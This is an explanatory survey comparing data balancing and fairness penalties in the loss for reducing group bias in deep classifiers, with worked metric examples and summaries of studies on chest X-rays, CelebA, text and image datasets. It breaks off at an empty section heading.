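# Fairness terms in the training loss versus data balancing for reducing bias in deep classifiers

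## What is being compared, and how fairness is measured

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or online comments, into categories. It can be accurate overall and still make many more mistakes about one demographic group than about another. Two common remedies are to balance the training data, so that examples from small groups count for more, and to add a term that penalises unequal treatment of groups to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Adding the term takes more work, because someone has to choose which inequality to penalise and how heavily. Researchers disagree about whether it achieves anything that balancing does not.

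Chest X-rays make a good running example. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) used two large public collections of scans to train a separate binary (yes-or-no) classifier for each of three labels: pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), fracture, and "No Finding", which means that the scan shows no disease. Each classifier takes an image x and produces a score f(x) between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a prediction ŷ of 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), which we can compare with the true label y.

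A sensitive attribute is a recorded trait, here race, sex or age, used to divide people into groups and compare the classifier's behaviour between them. A group is everyone who shares a value of the attribute, such as women, and a cell is everyone in a group who shares a true label, such as women with healthy scans. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

Cells can differ enormously in size. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that many fairness experiments use, has 71,629 women without blond hair in its training set and only 1,387 men with it, by the count of Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. (They, like several others in this literature, call cells "groups", which causes some confusion when one reads the papers side by side.)

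### Ordinary training and the two remedies

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network f that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong the score is for one example. Every example counts equally. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so a network that gets most of them wrong pays very little for it.

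Data balancing puts a weight wᵢ on each example:

(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The engineer fixes the weights before training, usually so that small groups or cells count for more. Drawing examples with probability proportional to their weight has the same aim, and subsampling, which discards examples from the large cells, gives the discarded examples a weight of zero. Zhang and colleagues equalised the sizes of the groups, which leaves each group's base rate unchanged, whereas Idrissi and colleagues equalised the sizes of the cells, which makes the base rates equal too.

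A fairness regulariser leaves the examples alone and adds a second quantity to the loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × U(f)

Here U(f) measures how unequally the model treats the groups, and λ, the penalty strength, sets how much weight this gets relative to ordinary error. Most fairness metrics count thresholded predictions, and these counts change in jumps, so they provide no usable gradient for training. U must therefore be a surrogate, a smooth substitute for the metric. For example, one penalty in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) is the absolute difference between the two groups' average unthresholded scores, recomputed on each small batch of training examples. Other regularisers use other surrogates, and a small surrogate value does not guarantee a small gap in actual decisions.

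Two further methods appear in nearly every comparison. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, trains the network to minimise the highest average loss in any cell. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the training procedure that most later studies adopt. It keeps one weight per cell. At each step it multiplies a cell's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the cell's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network on the weighted loss. This resembles reweighting, except that the weights change during training in response to the cells' losses. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global one), some fixed set of weights would give the same solution. The losses of deep networks are not convex, however, and Sagawa and colleagues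 constructed a non-convex case in which no fixed weights give the same solution. Group DRO is also not a fairness regulariser in the sense above, since it penalises the highest loss rather than the difference between groups.

Post-processing changes the outputs of a model that has already been trained. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose a separate threshold for each group so that the groups' error rates match, sometimes with a random element in the decision. This takes little compute because it needs no retraining. But it requires each person's group at prediction time, whereas balancing and regularisers need that information only during training.

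### Five ways to score a classifier

Fairness is measured with many metrics because whether a model appears biased, and against whom, can depend on the metric. Zhang and colleagues note that in the "No Finding" task, an ordinarily trained model clears a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, among both the sick and the healthy. Yet the two groups show no significant difference in AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients without fixing a threshold.

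Most of the numbers come from two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) of a group is the share of its truly positive members whom the classifier marks positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of its truly negative members whom the classifier marks positive. Write q for the share of the whole group that the classifier marks positive, A for the group with the historical advantage and B for the other. The metrics are then:

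- Statistical parity difference (SPD) = q(B) − q(A)
- Equal opportunity difference = TPR(B) − TPR(A)
- Average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR(B) − FPR(A)) + (TPR(B) − TPR(A))]
- Equalised odds gap = the larger of |TPR(B) − TPR(A)| and |FPR(B) − FPR(A)|
- Worst-group accuracy = the share of correct predictions in whichever cell (or, in some studies, group) has the lowest share

The signs of the differences follow Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, which describes a widely used open-source toolkit. Zero means parity, and a negative value favours group A, provided that a positive prediction is favourable. Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, give the same formula for SPD but interpret its sign backwards. For most purposes, only the size of the difference matters.

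A worse problem with average odds difference is that its two halves can cancel. Suppose group A has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and group B has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The classifier makes both kinds of error more often for group B, yet the average odds difference is zero. The equalised odds gap avoids this problem, and the formula above, which is the one in Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, gives 0.1. Some authors add the two absolute differences instead, which would give 0.2. The equalised odds penalty in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* does this with average scores. The same classifier can therefore score 0, 0.1 or 0.2 on measures that sound like the same criterion, so comparing figures across papers requires checking the formula.

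Worst-group accuracy measures a level of performance rather than a gap between groups. With two groups and two labels, the four cell accuracies are each group's TPR and 1 − FPR, so it uses the same rates as the equalised odds gap. But a gap can close because the better-served group gets worse while no group improves, which critics call levelling down. Worst-group accuracy cannot rise that way. It can also reveal failures that an average hides. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network to convergence on CelebA's hair colours, and it reached 94.8% accuracy on new photographs overall but 41.1% in its worst cell.

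On real data, the metrics can rank tasks differently by bias. In *FFB*, a large benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary networks to predict several CelebA labels and compared women with men. By statistical parity, which compares rates of positive predictions, "attractive" was a more biased task than "wavy hair", with a difference of about 52 percentage points versus 34. By equal opportunity, which compares true-positive rates, "wavy hair" was more biased, with a difference of about 40 points versus 36.

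All five metrics also depend on the threshold. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare findings on chest X-rays, argues that a fairness report should state the rule that converts scores into decisions, because moving the threshold changes which patients the model misses.

### Why the metrics pull apart

A classifier can satisfy equalised odds exactly and still mark different shares of two groups as positive. In an example with 100 people in each group, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B have a positive true label. The classifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, so equalised odds holds. In group A it marks 54 of the 60 positives and 4 of the 40 negatives as positive, a total of 58 people. In group B it marks 27 of the 30 positives and 7 of the 70 negatives as positive, a total of 34. It therefore marks 58% of group A and 34% of group B as positive, an absolute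 SPD of 0.24.

Suppose parity requires marking 46% of each group as positive. One way to achieve this is to miss 12 more of the actual positives in group A and mark 12 more of the actual negatives in group B as positive. The table compares the result with the original classifier, a perfect classifier, and one that ignores the evidence and marks each person as positive with a probability of 46%. It shows absolute differences.

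| Classifier | Marked positive, A / B | SPD | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference | Equalised odds gap | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% / 34% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Adjusted for parity | 46% / 46% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 70% | 78% |
| Perfect | 60% / 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 46% / 46% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46% | 50% |

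The perfect classifier has the largest SPD of the four. This is no quirk of the numbers. For any group with base rate p,

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

q(A) − q(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (TPR − FPR)

which in the example is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The right-hand side is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is as likely to mark a negative person as a positive one, so its predictions carry no information about the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the result this way and add a geometric picture. Fix q, and the pairs of FPR and TPR open to a group lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. In the example the slopes are −0.67 for group A and −2.33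 for group B. Lines with different slopes cross once, and these cross where TPR and FPR both equal q, which is the random classifier in the last row. The result itself is older: *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits it to Barocas and colleagues.

The conflict only rules out zero on both metrics at once, so a model that starts out bad on both can still improve on both. It disappears if equalised odds is relaxed to require only equal true-positive rates, as *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical mortgage lender whose classifier marks 30% of each group positive, with a TPR of 0.7 in each but an FPR of 0.10 in one group and about 0.26 in the other. SPD and equal opportunity difference are therefore both zero, but the equalised odds gap is not.

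The choice of metric depends partly on whether the labels are accurate. Hardt and colleagues object that statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, and that it lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This objection is strong if the labels are accurate. But statistical parity needs no labels, and Bargh and colleagues note that auditors and some legal frameworks rely on it for that reason. Where the labels record past human decisions, as in hiring, equal error rates may only mean that the classifier reproduces past prejudice equally accurately for each group. The case for equal error rates seems stronger for X-rays, since disease can really be more common in one group. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) treats equal miss rates as crucial in many healthcare applications.

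### The question in exact form

The question is whether adding a fairness term to the loss reduces a named gap more than balancing the data alone, at the same accuracy and on people who were not in the training data. The answer can change with the gap measured, the baseline, the accuracy at which the methods are compared, and the people they are tested on.

Any comparison of the two methods has to name its fairness metric. When base rates differ between groups, a regulariser that drives statistical parity difference (SPD) to zero must leave either an equalised odds gap or a useless model. The same experiment can therefore show the loss term doing better than data balancing on one metric and worse on another.

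Methods have to be compared at equal accuracy because a small gap is easy to get on its own. A model that gives everybody the same answer, for example, has no gap. Han and colleagues found that for most regularisers, increasing the penalty strength shrinks the gap but generally lowers accuracy, so we can't learn much about a method from its gap without also knowing its accuracy.

"Balancing alone" also needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues added their penalties on top of balanced batches, so setting λ to zero gave back plain balancing, and their comparison isolates what the penalty contributes. A study that applies the penalty to unbalanced data instead tests whether it can replace balancing. Newer work still runs such comparisons. For example, *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares its own method with ERM, resampling and Group DRO across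 eight groups that combine sex, ethnicity and age.

Fairness is measured on unseen people because deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and gaps in error rates on that data then nearly disappear whatever the method. The CelebA network with 41.1% accuracy in its worst cell on new photographs had 99.9% accuracy in its worst cell on its training photographs.

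## The case for balancing the training data

In CelebA's training photographs, 24% of the women have blond hair but only 2% of the men do. A network can therefore lower its average loss by using signs of sex to predict hair colour, but the extra mistakes fall mostly on the few blond men. Advocates of data balancing think much of the unfairness arises this way. If blond hair were equally common among women and men in the training data, sex alone would not help predict whether someone is blond, and the network would gain less from using it as a shortcut. Balancing achieves this just by weighting the training data, so the loss needs no extra term, and there is no surrogate to choose or λ to tune.

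Idrissi and colleagues use a small artificial problem to show how balancing works. Each example has a core feature that always matches the label, a spurious feature that usually matches it, and 1,200 features of random noise. The features are scaled so that a linear classifier learns the spurious feature first. Under ordinary training, it relies on that feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions from their noise, which doesn't help on new data. After subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so the classifier relies on the core feature instead.

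Balancing the data reduces the value of the shortcut but may not eliminate it, because the group can still be informative in combination with other features even when it is independent of the label. Whether making the two independent is the right fix depends on how the bias got into the data.

### Which weights to use

The best-known weights come from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. An example with label y in group a gets the weight

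w(y, a) = P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a)

where each P is a share of the training set. The numerator is the share that the cell would have if label and group were independent, and the denominator is the share it really has. Cells that are rarer than independence would predict get weights above 1.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 people, group A has 60 positives and group B has 30. The 90 positives make up 0.45 of the 200 people, group A makes up 0.5, and the positives in group A make up 0.3. Each positive in group A therefore gets a weight of 0.45 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.75. The table shows the other three weights, next to the weights that would make all four cells the same size.

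| Cell | People | Kamiran–Calders weight | Weighted count | Equal-cell weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 60 | 0.75 | 45 | 0.833 | 50 |
| A, negative | 40 | 1.375 | 55 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, positive | 30 | 1.5 | 45 | 1.667 | 50 |
| B, negative | 70 | 0.786 | 55 | 0.714 | 50 |

Both schemes give the two groups the same weighted base rate. Kamiran–Calders weights leave the overall base rate at 45% and the groups at their original sizes. Weighting the cells equally raises the base rate to 50%. That change is small here but would be large for a rare disease, because the classifier would train as if half the patients were ill. Subsampling to equal cells would keep 30 people from each cell and discard the other 80.

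Balancing group size alone changes nothing in this example. The groups already have 100 members each, so every weight is 1, the base rates stay at 60% and 30%, and label and group remain dependent. Zhang and colleagues balanced their chest X-rays this way, so their comparison doesn't test the strongest form of the argument for balancing.

What do the Kamiran–Calders weights do to a model's decisions? *Reweighting is not Harmless* gives an exact answer for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, provided that it takes the group as an input, has the right form for the data and has plenty of examples. The weights shift the log-odds of every score in a group by

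log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

where the odds are the score divided by one minus the score. In the example, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.55 in group A and grow by a factor of 1.91 in group B. A person in group A with a score of 0.60 drops to 0.45, and a person in group B with a score of 0.30 rises to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, we would get the same decisions by leaving the original scores alone and requiring about 0.65 from group A and 0.34 from group B.

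So the weights work much like separate thresholds for each group, and they bring the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021), which describes a fairness toolkit for the R programming language, accordingly lists statistical parity as the metric that this reweighting targets. A deep network that sees only an X-ray has no group input, so it would have to make the shift using whatever signs of the group the image contains, and the effect may be less regular.

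Pulling the rates together has a drawback when the base rates really do differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* measured it on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. In one setting, a minority made up 20% of the people and had the condition more often than the majority, at 13.5% against 10%. With logistic regression, Kamiran–Calders weights cut the statistical parity difference from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the gap in miss rates from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But about three-quarters of the reduction in the miss-rate gap came from missing more cases in the minority, where the miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. A small neural network showed nearly the same rise. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gaps would not have noticed the harm to the minority.

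### Can weights deliver equalised odds?

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, looked for weights that target error rates instead. Their reasoning starts from how logistic regression settles. At the minimum of the weighted loss, the overestimates and underestimates within each group cancel out. (With one two-valued attribute as an input and no other penalty on the model, this follows from calculus. With several attributes, it needs an extra assumption that the groups' data are independent.) For one group, let P and N be the total weights of its positive and negative examples, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores that the model gives them. Then

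P × (1 − m₁) = N × m₀

The averages m₁ and m₀ are smoothed versions of the true-positive and false-positive rates. If equalised odds holds in this smoothed sense, m₁ and m₀ are the same in every group, so P/N must be too. The first proposition is therefore that equalised odds requires the weighted class distribution to be the same in every group. Unweighted training violates this condition when base rates differ between groups. Kamiran–Calders weights satisfy it, and in the example they give both groups a ratio of 45 to 55.

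In the second proposition, P = N, so the equation reduces to m₁ + m₀ = 1 in every group. Because this sum is the same in every group, the smoothed average odds difference is zero. Equal-sized cells satisfy P = N. The FairBalance weight, which is the size of the group divided by the size of the cell, also satisfies it, and still gives larger groups more total weight.

That is a weaker guarantee than equalised odds, since the two differences that average odds difference averages can cancel. It also covers only average scores on the training data, not thresholded decisions on new people. The first proposition also doesn't constrain a network that fits its training data perfectly. In that case m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, so both sides of the equation are zero and any weights satisfy it. This is related to why reweighting tends to lose its effect in long training.

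Yu and colleagues tested the idea on eight tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, using only logistic regression. They repeated each experiment on 30 random splits. FairBalance was in the top rank for smoothed average odds difference on all eight datasets. The older Kamiran–Calders weights did better on the smoothed gap in true-positive rates, where they were in the top rank on six datasets and FairBalance was on four.

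The thresholded results are more uneven. On census incomes, with groups defined by both sex and race, FairBalance cut the largest average odds difference between groups from 0.14 to 0.03, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. On credit-card defaults, it cut the smoothed difference from 0.08 to 0.01 but raised the difference in actual decisions from 0.06 to 0.13, and accuracy fell from 81% to 69%. This is probably because weighting the labels one-to-one moves many scores across the 0.5 threshold, and more in some groups than in others. On the same data, Kamiran–Calders weights kept accuracy at 81% and slightly reduced the difference in decisions. Regularisers have to rely on surrogates, which can improve without making the decisions fairer, and these results suggest that balancing doesn't fully avoid this problem.

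### The evidence from deep networks

Idrissi and colleagues supply the best-known evidence that balancing is enough for deep networks. They compared seven training methods on four datasets:

- CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the attribute is sex.
- Waterbirds, which consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The attribute is the background.
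- MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never".
- CivilComments, a set of online comments that the classifier marks as toxic or not. The attribute is whether a comment mentions one of several identities, such as a religion or a race.

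The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and ran each five times. They then chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-cell accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples used for such choices. The balancing methods had four hyperparameters to tune, and Group DRO had five.

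The table shows worst-cell accuracy on test data, in per cent, for the main methods. The last two columns give the mean over the four datasets under harder conditions. For the first of these, the researchers selected models by average validation accuracy, as they would have to without group labels. For the second, they considered only models with weak regularisation, meaning no early stopping and little weight decay (a penalty on large network weights).

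| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, no group labels for selection | Mean, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Reweighting labels only | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Reweighting cells | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Subsampling cells | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
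| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Group DRO has the highest mean because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0 and the next-best method scored 69.6. MultiNLI was the only dataset where the methods that use group labels in training differed significantly. Over the other three, subsampling averages 82.2 and Group DRO 81.3. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per pass through the data, because it trains on only a small part of the data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling got the best result on that dataset with 224 training images.

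Idrissi and colleagues think MultiNLI is different because few of its sentences contain negation words. The shortcut helps the network on few examples, so removing it brings little benefit. Subsampling to equalise the six cells would leave about 9,000 of the 206,000 sentence pairs. Early-stopped reweighting has a similar effect, since training ends before the network has used all of the large cells. Group DRO can raise the weight of a cell where the network performs poorly without losing as much data. This explanation is plausible, though they offer it as a conjecture. They conclude that simple balancing may work only where the spurious correlation covers most of the data.

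Reweighting depends heavily on regularisation. With little regularisation, reweighting cells lost 12 points and Group DRO 10.3, while subsampling lost only 1.5, so the researchers recommend trying subsampling first.

Selecting models without group labels hurt every method by 10 to 24 points. ERM with group labels in the validation set reached 73.5%, compared with 61.2% for cell reweighting without them. If group labels are scarce, it seems better to use them in the validation set than to balance the training set. Balancing only the class labels requires no group labels in training, and it beat ERM when done by reweighting. Doing it by subsampling averaged 69.6%, which was worse than ERM, possibly because subsampling leaves so few examples from the smallest cells.

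Ordinary training also fails less badly in these results than in those of Sagawa and colleagues. On CelebA, ERM reaches 79.7%, compared with their 41.1%, presumably because Idrissi and colleagues stopped training early and chose the model by its accuracy on the worst cell. Balancing the cells adds another 5 or 6 points.

Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing performs roughly as well as Group DRO, but they tested no fairness regulariser and measured neither SPD nor equalised odds. Worst-cell accuracy does limit the equalised odds gap when there are two groups and two labels. If every cell is at least 85.6% accurate, as with subsampling on CelebA, the groups' true-positive rates can differ by at most 14.4 points, and so can their false-positive rates. A regulariser might well reduce the gap far below that limit, but this experiment couldn't have shown it. Only two of the four datasets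 involve demographic groups.

### Balancing text classifiers

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained networks to predict a person's profession, out of 28, from an online biography. They compared the true-positive rates of women and men for each profession and combined the differences into one figure, their root mean square. They tried balancing the training data in three ways: equal numbers of women and men overall, equal numbers within each profession, and equal numbers in all 56 combinations of gender and profession.

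| Balance | Method | Training examples | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal groups overall | Reweighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal groups within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal groups within each profession | Subsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Equal cells | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
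| Equal cells | Subsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing the overall sizes of the groups had almost no effect, as the argument from independence predicts. Balancing within each profession makes label and group independent but keeps common professions common. (In the 60/30 example, this gives exactly the Kamiran–Calders weights, because the two groups are the same size.) The researchers judged that subsampling to this target gave the best compromise. Making all cells equal in size gave the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by more than seven points. Oddly, reweighting and subsampling gave very different results for the same target, and the method that did better for one target did worse for the other, so the effect of balancing evidently depends on both the target and the method.

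The same study also compares balancing with adversarial training, which is related to the fairness regulariser. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the person's group from the classifier's internal representation, and it penalises the classifier when the prediction is correct. On the biographies, the strongest adversarial method was more accurate than balancing (81.1% against 79.4%) but left a larger gap (12.6 against 9.7). On a second task, predicting the sentiment of tweets written in African American or Standard American English, the adversarial method was slightly better on both measures, with 74.5% accuracy and a gap of 18.5, against 74.0% and 21.5 for balancing. However, it took about 109 times as long as ordinary training, while balancing took less time than ordinary training. The researchers later acknowledged that the adversarial method does better with more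 tuning, so the comparison may unfairly favour balancing.

On the same tweets, Han, Baldwin and Cohn also tested a version of the network that takes the writer's group as an input. Without balancing, its gap was 65, about double the standard network's 31. With balancing, the gap fell to 13.8, and accuracy was higher than with balancing alone. The network had the same access to the group in both cases, but the group was a useful shortcut to the label only in the unbalanced data. This is about the clearest support for the argument in this literature, although such a network needs to know each person's group when it makes predictions.

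### Newer results

Some later methods that look like alternatives to balancing depend on it. In last-layer retraining, an engineer trains a network normally, then resets its final layer and retrains only that layer on held-out data. Earlier researchers had found that this raises worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data are imbalanced, which was hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using the same four datasets as Idrissi and colleagues. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out data had the same balance of cells as the training data, and large improvements when the balance was better. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the gains came from a difference in how networks represent examples they have and haven't seen. Two recent variants that use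 no group labels in retraining owed most of their gains to balancing the cells indirectly.

Other researchers have moved from one weight per cell to one weight per example. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each training example affects each group's loss, then reduces the weight of examples that help one group at the other's expense. On seven tabular datasets, this cut four kinds of gap, including statistical parity and equalised odds, by roughly half on average compared with unweighted training. Most of the tests used logistic regression. The method is also more complicated than simple balancing, because someone has to set limits on how much accuracy to trade away.

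The four benchmarks in the original comparison have at most six cells each. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) reran the same seven methods with up to 144 cells. They redrew pictures of things such as plants, animals and aircraft in different visual styles, using style as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Each class appeared mostly in one style in the training data, and they kept only 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples in the other combinations of class and style.

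Mussard and colleagues found that simple balancing performed well on nearly all of the eight datasets they tried. Subsampling often beat Group DRO, with the largest lead when the minority cells were smallest. They suggest that Group DRO puts too much weight on small, noisy cells, which a fixed scheme avoids.

As the number of classes and styles grew, however, ERM caught up. With 12 of each, no method that trains without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any dataset. Perhaps a network relies less on any one style when it sees each class in many. Worst-group accuracy also became a poor guide for tuning when there were many cells, because some cell nearly always does very badly by chance. With at least four classes and four styles, tuning subsampling on the average accuracy of the three worst cells gave better worst-group accuracy on test data. Artistic styles are only a rough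 stand-in for race or sex, but an audit that crosses several sensitive attributes will also have too few examples per cell.

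## The case for adding a fairness term to the loss

Balancing changes the training data but does not check whether the trained model treats the groups more equally. A fairness regulariser acts on the model's outputs. At every training step, the program measures how differently the model treats the groups, then adjusts the network to shrink the difference. The penalty applies for as long as the disparity remains, even if nobody anticipated the cause. The engineer can also choose which disparity to penalise, whereas Kamiran–Calders weights push the model towards statistical parity whether or not that is the goal.

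### Bias that survives balancing

The argument is strongest if models stay biased after training on balanced data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two collections of photographs of people. The network lists the objects in each COCO picture and names the action in each imSitu picture. To balance each collection, the researchers discarded images until every object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women.

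The researchers measured bias as leakage, the share of people whose gender a second network, the attacker, correctly predicts from the model's outputs alone. The test uses equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%. The true labels also leak gender, because some objects appear more often with women. The researchers therefore corrupted the true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, and measured their leakage. Bias amplification is the model's leakage minus that of the corrupted labels.

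| Training | Images | Leakage of true labels | Leakage of model | Bias amplification | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| COCO, original, with penalty | 22,826 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| COCO, balanced, with penalty | 6,156 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
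| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| imSitu, original, with penalty | 24,301 | 68.3 | 62.7 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| imSitu, balanced, with penalty | 14,684 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

(The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and wrongly added labels. The penalty is an adversarial one.)

Balancing removed most of the leakage from the labels but left bias amplification slightly higher than before. On imSitu, the attacker could still identify the person's gender about three times in four. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features, which engineers cannot balance. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and also appear more often with women. A network that uses children as a sign of cooking will wrongly predict cooking for women more often than for men. A perfect classifier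 trained on balanced data would leak nothing, since the labels leak nothing, but real classifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes can correlate with gender.

The experiment has weaknesses. The balanced COCO set has barely a quarter of the original images, so the comparison mixes the effect of balance with the effect of having less data. The attacker also received raw scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Raw scores carry more information, which probably inflates amplification in every row. The adversarial penalty trains against almost exactly what the attacker measures, which favors that method in the comparison.

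Leakage is also close to SPD, though it is not one of the usual fairness metrics. For a single yes-or-no prediction and equal-sized groups, the best attacker guesses one group for every positive prediction and the other for every negative one, which gives an accuracy of 50% plus half the absolute SPD. The results are therefore more relevant to statistical parity than to equalised odds.

Even so, the rows with balanced data directly show what a penalty adds to balancing, at least on this metric. On COCO, the penalty cut the model's leakage from 63.2% to 54.9% but lowered F1 by about four points.

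### Gap penalties

The simplest regulariser is the difference between the groups' average scores:

U = | mean score of group A − mean score of group B |

This is a surrogate for SPD. For equalised odds, a common version compares the groups separately among actual positives and actual negatives:

U = | m₁(A) − m₁(B) | + | m₀(A) − m₀(B) |

where m₁ and m₀ are again a group's average scores over its positives and its negatives. Keeping only the first half gives a penalty for equal opportunity.

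Suppose we compute these penalties on a batch of eight people. Group A has scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the last person's true label is negative. Group B has scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first person's true label is positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier classifies all eight people correctly.

Group A's average score is 0.65 and group B's is 0.35, so the statistical parity penalty is 0.30. A small increase in any group A score raises the penalty by a quarter of that increase, and the same increase in any group B score lowers it by as much. To reduce this penalty, gradient descent therefore lowers every score in group A and raises every score in group B, whatever the labels.

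The network adjusts log-odds rather than scores. A score f changes at a rate of f × (1 − f) per unit of log-odds, so scores near 0.5 change most. The table shows the push on each person's log-odds with λ = 1. The ordinary loss is cross-entropy, which pushes each person's log-odds by the label minus the score, divided by the batch size.

| Person | True label | Score | Push from ordinary loss | Push from statistical parity penalty | Push from equalised odds penalty |
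|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.013 | −0.023 | −0.030 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.038 | −0.053 | −0.070 |
| A3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.050 | −0.060 | −0.080 |
| A4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.240 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.050 | +0.060 | +0.240 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.050 | +0.060 | +0.080 |
| B3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.038 | +0.053 | +0.070 |
| B4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.013 | +0.023 | +0.030 |

For six of the eight people, the statistical parity penalty pushes the score in the opposite direction from the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss is stronger for all six when λ is below about 0.56, and the penalty is stronger for all six when λ is above about 0.83. At λ = 1, training would therefore start to lower the scores of people in group A whom the classifier had correctly marked positive.

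The equalised odds penalty pushes hardest on the scores of A4 and B1 because each is the only person in their cell, so their score alone determines the cell's average. Both scores are pushed towards the correct answer.

The direction of the push depends on the current gap. If group B's average rose above group A's, every sign in the statistical parity column would flip, whereas a balancing weight stays the same throughout training. (We can also rewrite the pushes as changing weights on the examples, which is one reason to think of the two remedies as versions of one method.)

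### Dependence penalties and adversarial training

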